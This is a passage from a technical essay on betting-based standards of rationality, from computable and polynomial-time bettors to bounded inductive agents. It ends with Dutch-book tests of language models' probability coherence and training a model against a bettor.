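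A reasoner can meet the criterion and still lose a lot, because the criterion requires only that each bettor's winnings have some limit, which can be very high. A reasoner trying to limit its losses would do better to cap the stakes, quote separate buying and selling prices, or refuse to bet.

### Detecting missed patterns

If the aim is to detect patterns, a bettor's winnings are evidence that the prices have missed something. By Ville's theorem, some bettor wins without limit in every world of probability zero, so the existence of a winner is almost no evidence of a missed pattern unless the winner comes from a restricted class. It makes sense to exclude strategies that no program can carry out, because the agent could not have used the patterns they rely on. The arguments about attainable norms and the bookie's knowledge are strongest here. The lucky guesser and the cheat are not objections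 in this case, because a lucky win reveals no pattern and the cheat's camera supplies information that is not in the earlier tosses.

Lopez-Wild's *Testing for Priors* uses the theory of randomness but involves no adversary. It develops a method for agents who are unsure which prior best represents their beliefs, and proves that a program could in principle carry it out.

However, the case for the restriction depends on what the agent can compute. If we give the agent and the bettors the same halting oracle, Putnam's argument applies again, with "computable using the oracle" in place of "computable". If an agent with the oracle ignored every bettor that also had it, the agent would miss patterns it could have used. The argument therefore supports matching the bettors to the agent's abilities. It justifies restricting the bettors to ordinary programs only if no real agent can do more than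 a program, which Lopez-Wild assumes.

Learning to predict every computable sequence is an intermediate case, since it requires an uncomputable oracle but can be strictly easier than solving the halting problem. Belot reports a theorem by Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum that a program with an oracle can learn to do this if and only if the oracle is high. A world must also be high to be Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random.

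Matching bettors to what real agents can do is also a reason to exclude some computable bettors. A program may need longer than the age of the universe to choose its second bet, and no real agent could have used the pattern it was looking for. Lopez-Wild infers that no real agent can satisfy an uncomputable norm, but real agents may be unable to satisfy some computable norms too.

Uncomputable bettors are still useful for describing what an agent fails to learn. For example, the fair-coin reasoner fails to converge in the world of Ω's digits. Bettors with a halting oracle can detect this failure, but lower semicomputable bettors miss it. It would be harsh to call the reasoner irrational for this failure, but a theory of what reasoners can learn has to account for it.

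One can also defend a standard as an ideal even if nobody meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an incoherent agent may still be rational if it has managed its opinions as well as it can, given its goals and limits. Lopez-Wild objects that ideal theories count all humans as irrational and so cannot distinguish a careful planner from someone who relies on horoscopes.

One reply uses Belot's idea of ranking priors. One prior is at least as rational as another if it meets the chosen principle for every chance law for which the other does. The ranking depends heavily on the principle. For coins of every bias, strict deference ranks the fair-coin prior above Laplace's rule, even though the fair-coin prior learns nothing about the bias. The order reverses if the principle requires only that next-bit predictions converge to the chances. A betting criterion could similarly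 rank reasoners by the sets of bettors they withstand. Uncomputable bettors could then count in the comparison without making every agent that loses to one irrational.

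## Bettors with limited time, and tests on language models

No computable reasoner can withstand every computable bettor, but a reasoner can withstand a whole class of bettors that run faster than it does. The usual class is polynomial-time bettors, such as the traders in the logical induction criterion. Researchers, however, can place only finitely many bets against a language model.

### Polynomial-time randomness

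A sequence is **polynomial-time random** if no martingale computable in polynomial time can win without limit by betting on it at fair-coin odds. Under a time limit of n³, for example, a bettor has about a billion steps to compute its capital after 1,000 bits.

In *Resource-Bounded Measure*, Lutz (2011) uses such bettors to measure sets of computational problems. A yes-or-no problem becomes a world whose nth bit is the answer for the nth binary string. There are about 2ᵐ strings of length m, so a time limit polynomial in the number of bits is exponential in m. The class E consists of the problems that programs can solve within such a limit, 2ᶜᵐ for some constant c.

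For every problem in E, some polynomial-time bettor works out each answer, stakes everything on it and doubles its capital each time, so no world in E is polynomial-time random. But no single polynomial-time bettor wins in all of these worlds. Given any such bettor, a program can build a world by always adding the bit that leaves the bettor with less capital. The program only approximates the capital, but it halves the permitted error with each bit, so the bettor can gain only a bounded amount in total. The program runs fast enough for its world to belong to E.

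Lutz therefore defines a set of problems as having measure zero in E if one polynomial-time bettor wins on all its members in E, and measure one if its complement has measure zero. Ordinary probability cannot make these distinctions because E is countable, so all its subsets have probability zero. The result for E depends little on the order of betting. *Polynomial-Time Random Oracles and Separating Complexity Classes* (2018) notes that even polynomial-time bettors who choose which bit to bet on next cannot win on all of EXP, a larger class with time limits such as 2 to the power m².

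*Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) describes a finer measure, dimension, which also accounts for how fast a bettor wins. The dimension of a set is, roughly, the smallest s for which some bettor's capital keeps reaching 2⁽¹⁻ˢ⁾ⁿ after n bits in every world in the set. If every second bit is 0, a bettor can double its capital every two bits, and the set of such worlds has dimension 1/2.

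Time limits can also make randomness depend on which sequence a bettor reads first. Suppose fast programs that use random bits can solve every problem solvable within some time limit that grows faster than every polynomial. *Closure of resource-bounded randomness notions under polynomial time permutations* (2017) shows that there are then two sequences A and B such that A is polynomial-time random and B is polynomial-time random even for bettors who can read A. Yet a fast program can compute A from B, which Martin-Löf randomness would not allow for such a pair.

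### Why the reasoner needs more time than its bettors

No program can list exactly the bettors that always answer, but a program can list the polynomial-time ones by giving each a time limit. A bettor that hasn't answered within its limit bets nothing. A reasoner can run more and more of these bettors and combine their capital as in Ville's theorem.

This need not take much longer than polynomial time. Suppose the kth bettor can take at most nᵏ steps and joins after 2 to the power 2ᵏ bits. After a million bits, only four bettors have joined, and none takes more than n⁴ steps. The running time grows roughly like n to the power log log n, which eventually exceeds every polynomial, though the exponent grows very slowly. The reasoner can safely ignore each bettor until it joins, because a bettor that wins without limit also does so from any later bit on.

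A program can build a polynomial-time random world, again by adding bits on which the combined bettor does not gain. In that world, a reasoner with fair-coin prices is safe from every polynomial-time bettor. If the bettors' stakes vary continuously with the prices, the reasoner can instead set prices at which the combined bettor cannot gain, and is then safe in every world. The logical induction algorithm sets prices on sentences this way.

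A bettor with slightly more time than the reasoner can still win. It can run the reasoner's own program to find each price in advance and, as in Putnam's argument, win without limit in the world where the cheaper outcome always occurs. Giving the reasoner more time stops this bettor, but one with even more time can beat it.

### Choosing instead of pricing

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply the same approach to choices. In each round an agent picks one of finitely many options, states an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent did not pick, because that reward may depend on the choice itself. For example, one option might give a reward of 0.50, while a second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that always picks the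 first option does as well as it can, but it would count as losing 0.50 in every round under a criterion that compared it with the second.

The agent has to take certain hypotheses into account, typically all those that a program can compute within some time limit g(t) in round t. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A **boundedly rational inductive agent** meets two conditions:

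- **No overestimation.** The average amount by which its estimates exceed its rewards eventually stays below any positive level.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The total of reward minus promise over these tests must tend to minus infinity, as measured in the rounds where the hypothesis promises more than the estimate.

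Suppose one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π in round t, and another pays a known amount xₜ. One hypothesis recommends the second option and promises xₜ. Since the option always pays that amount, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn 0.50 on average. The surplus over the promise builds up, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument applies to any promise below 0.50. Since the agent may not overestimate, its rewards must on average keep up with the larger of 0.50 and xₜ, which requires choosing the better option in nearly every round.

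Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. In round n, hypothesis i receives an allowance, such as 1/(n·i²). The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and keeps the reward. No bid can exceed the bidder's wealth. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that the agent keeps rejecting must have lost an unlimited amount by receiving less reward than it bid. The agent's total overestimate never exceeds the total allowances paid out, which in this example come to about 16 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round.

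The agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses. If they run in time g(t), it can run in g(t) multiplied by any suitable function that grows without bound, however slowly. Time g(t) alone is not enough if the agent infinitely often has more than one option and estimates its reward at less than 1. If the agent ran in time g(t), some hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent was not going to choose and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing its promises.

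If a fast program can identify an option whose reward is guaranteed to be at least Lₜ, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of the Lₜ. A similar guarantee holds when rewards are random with means μₜ, meaning that the average of reward minus μₜ tends to zero over every infinite set of rounds that a program can select within the agent's own time limit. This adapts Church's definition of randomness to limited time and changing means. The selection programs must be allowed as much time as the agent because the agent decides when to test each hypothesis, and it could unfairly reject a good one if it could pick out the unlucky rounds.

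Ville's complaint about frequencies also applies to the guarantees, because they concern averages. An agent that meets both conditions can still take nothing instead of a guaranteed 0.50 in every round whose number is a perfect square. After 10,000 rounds it has given up 50, and its total loss grows without limit while its average loss per round tends to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also imply coherence properties like those of logical inductors.

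### A fixed class of tests

These guarantees hold only in the limit. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, fix the tests and the permitted error in advance. A predictor gives each individual i a probability pᵢ of some outcome, such as surviving for five years after a diagnosis. The true probabilities pᵢ* may all be 0 or 1. A test A reads an individual and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. The predictor is **outcome indistinguishable** for a class of tests, with error ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

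|Pr[A(i, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(i, outcome drawn with probability pᵢ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, but no test in the class can distinguish the two groups. The predictor can then pass these tests by giving every patient a 1/2 probability of survival.

We can also treat the test as a bettor. Let a(i) = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0), which is 1, 0 or −1. The difference inside the bars is then the average of a(i)(pᵢ* − pᵢ), the expected profit per individual of a bettor who buys a(i) tickets at price pᵢ. The predictor passes if this expected profit or loss is at most ε.

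Dwork and colleagues prove that if each test is a circuit with at most s logic gates, there is a predictor with O(s/ε²) gates that passes them all, however complicated the true probabilities are. The construction starts with a simple predictor and repeatedly corrects it with a test that it fails. For example, it can start with pᵢ = 1/2 for everyone. If the bettor's expected profit exceeds ε, we change each pᵢ to pᵢ + ε·a(i), cut off at 0 and 1. If the bettor expects to lose more than ε, we subtract ε·a(i) instead. Let D be the average of (pᵢ − pᵢ*)². Each correction gives

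new D < D − 2ε·ε + ε² = D − ε².

D starts at 1/4 or less and cannot become negative, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 25 when ε = 0.1. Each correction adds one test and some arithmetic to the predictor, which gives the bound. The method does not require the true probabilities, because a sample of real outcomes is enough to find a test that the predictor fails. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies how large such samples must be and allows tests that use random choices.

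The same bound holds if the tests also receive the prediction for the individual in question. It is much larger if they can also query the predictor on other individuals. With q such queries per test, each correction needs q copies of the current predictor, so the size can grow to s·q^O(1/ε²). For ten queries and 25 corrections, the factor is about 10²⁵. The bound is larger still if the tests have access to the predictor's code.

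Some of this growth appears unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues construct tests that use the predictor's own answers. One test checks that the predictor solves a moderately hard problem for some individuals, another uses those answers to check a harder problem, and so on. Each test is fast, but the predictor has to solve the hardest problem to pass them all. On a standard assumption about how long it takes to count groups of mutually connected points in a network, no predictor can pass such tests in time bounded by a fixed polynomial in the tests' running time and 1/ε. They therefore argue that auditors should be able to query a prediction algorithm, because its past predictions alone do not allow such strong tests.

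A fixed error also allows a bettor's total gains to grow without limit. With ε = 0.01, a bettor can expect to make £0.009 per individual without violating the criterion, for an expected total of £90 after 10,000 bets. To rule out such gains, the permitted error would have to shrink over time.

### Dutch books against language models

A Dutch book makes a profit whatever happens, so researchers can use one to test a language model's probabilities without waiting for outcomes. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's stock return for 100 pairs of a stock and a date. They divided the return into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges, 14 events in all. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee with total stakes of £1. If one makes the probabilities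 coherent while keeping the largest change to any of them as small as possible, that largest change equals this profit.

In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges of a return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination gains about £0.011 whatever the return is.

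The average guaranteed profit ranged from £0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to £0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts, although accuracy varied far less than coherence. In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became less coherent when the request mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. When the request covered all 14 events at once, the incoherence almost disappeared.

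*From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) reports a similar effect. The researchers built 30 scenarios from forecasting questions and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked related questions in separate chats, almost every combination of model and probability rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios. When they asked the questions within one chat, Gemini allowed a Dutch book in 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma in only one scenario.

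The researchers also tested how models update. Five open models had to identify invented proteins from a series of measurements, given all the relevant probabilities. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model's final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below an exact Bayesian's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian when a formula gave the answer. In harder cases without a formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well only when it could run code.

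### Training a model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy proves that ordinary training can produce incoherence between contexts. Suppose half the training texts assert a claim and half deny it, with 60 percent asserting it in one style and 40 percent in another. A model that predicts the texts perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.60 in the first style and 0.40 in the second. A bettor can sell the model a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true for £0.60 in the first style, buy the same bet for £0.40 in the second, and gain £0.20 whether the claim is true or false. Both probabilities correctly predict what the texts say, and they conflict only if users treat them as probabilities that the claim is true.

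The same work measured four small models and then trained one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, against a bettor. The bettor looked for guaranteed profits from bets on a statement and its negation, or on one statement in two question formats, and training penalized the model for any such profit. In two of the first four runs, the model became coherent but uninformative. It either answered 0.5 to everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term that rewards probabilities close to the truth, and compared the results.

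| Guaranteed profit per £1 staked | Ordinary training | With calibration term | With calibration term and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and negation (median) | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same statement in two formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

Accuracy on new facts was 85 percent with both additions and 83 percent with ordinary training. Eight of ten runs avoided the earlier collapse. The calibration term did not improve agreement between formats, so that improvement came from the bettor. But low profits can be misleading. Before any such training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model looked almost perfectly coherent within a single format, partly because it was nearly certain about almost everything.

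### Coherence over time

A model can also be coherent today but forecast that its own predictions will shift in a particular direction. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, studied this in statistical models and neural networks, but not in language models. They compare a model's current prediction with the average it forecasts for its predictions after new data. If D is the largest difference between these two distributions in the probability of any event, a bettor can guarantee itself up to D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. For example, if a model gives rain a probability of 50 percent but forecasts that this will move to 60 percent on average, D is 0.1 and the bettor can guarantee itself up to about 9 percent of that wealth.

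The test generates new data from the model's own predictions, updates the model on them and records how the prediction moves. Before each round, a bettor bets that the next movement will follow the average direction of the earlier ones. If the model is coherent, the bettor's capital is a martingale, so the test uses Ville's inequality and rejects coherence if the capital reaches 20 times its starting value. The test never rejected an exact Bayesian model. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, was often the most accurate model but was much less coherent than some less accurate ones.

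### What a finite set of bets can reveal

A Dutch book proves that the quoted prices are incoherent, but finding none proves little about prices that were not quoted. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur and a model prices each at 0.40. Any two of these prices are coherent together, but a bettor who sells the model a £1 ticket on each outcome collects £1.20 and pays out only £1. Andrews and Sarkar note that their measure never falls as they add events, and that a forecaster who is certain of one outcome is coherent, however absurd that outcome is.

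Finitely many bets also cannot settle whether a reasoner meets a criterion about unlimited winnings. Whatever prices the reasoner has set so far, its later prices could be safe or could let a bettor win without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. A logical inductor can therefore fail every Dutch book test for its first million days, and a market that passes all those tests can still be exploitable.

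A language model with fixed weights that reads a limited amount of text has only finitely many possible inputs. If it always gives the same price for the same text, a bettor could store all its prices in a huge but fixed table and look each one up in constant time. This bettor runs in polynomial time, and its winnings grow without limit in the world where the outcome the model prices lower always occurs. So no such model can be safe from all polynomial-time bettors in every world, whatever its test results.
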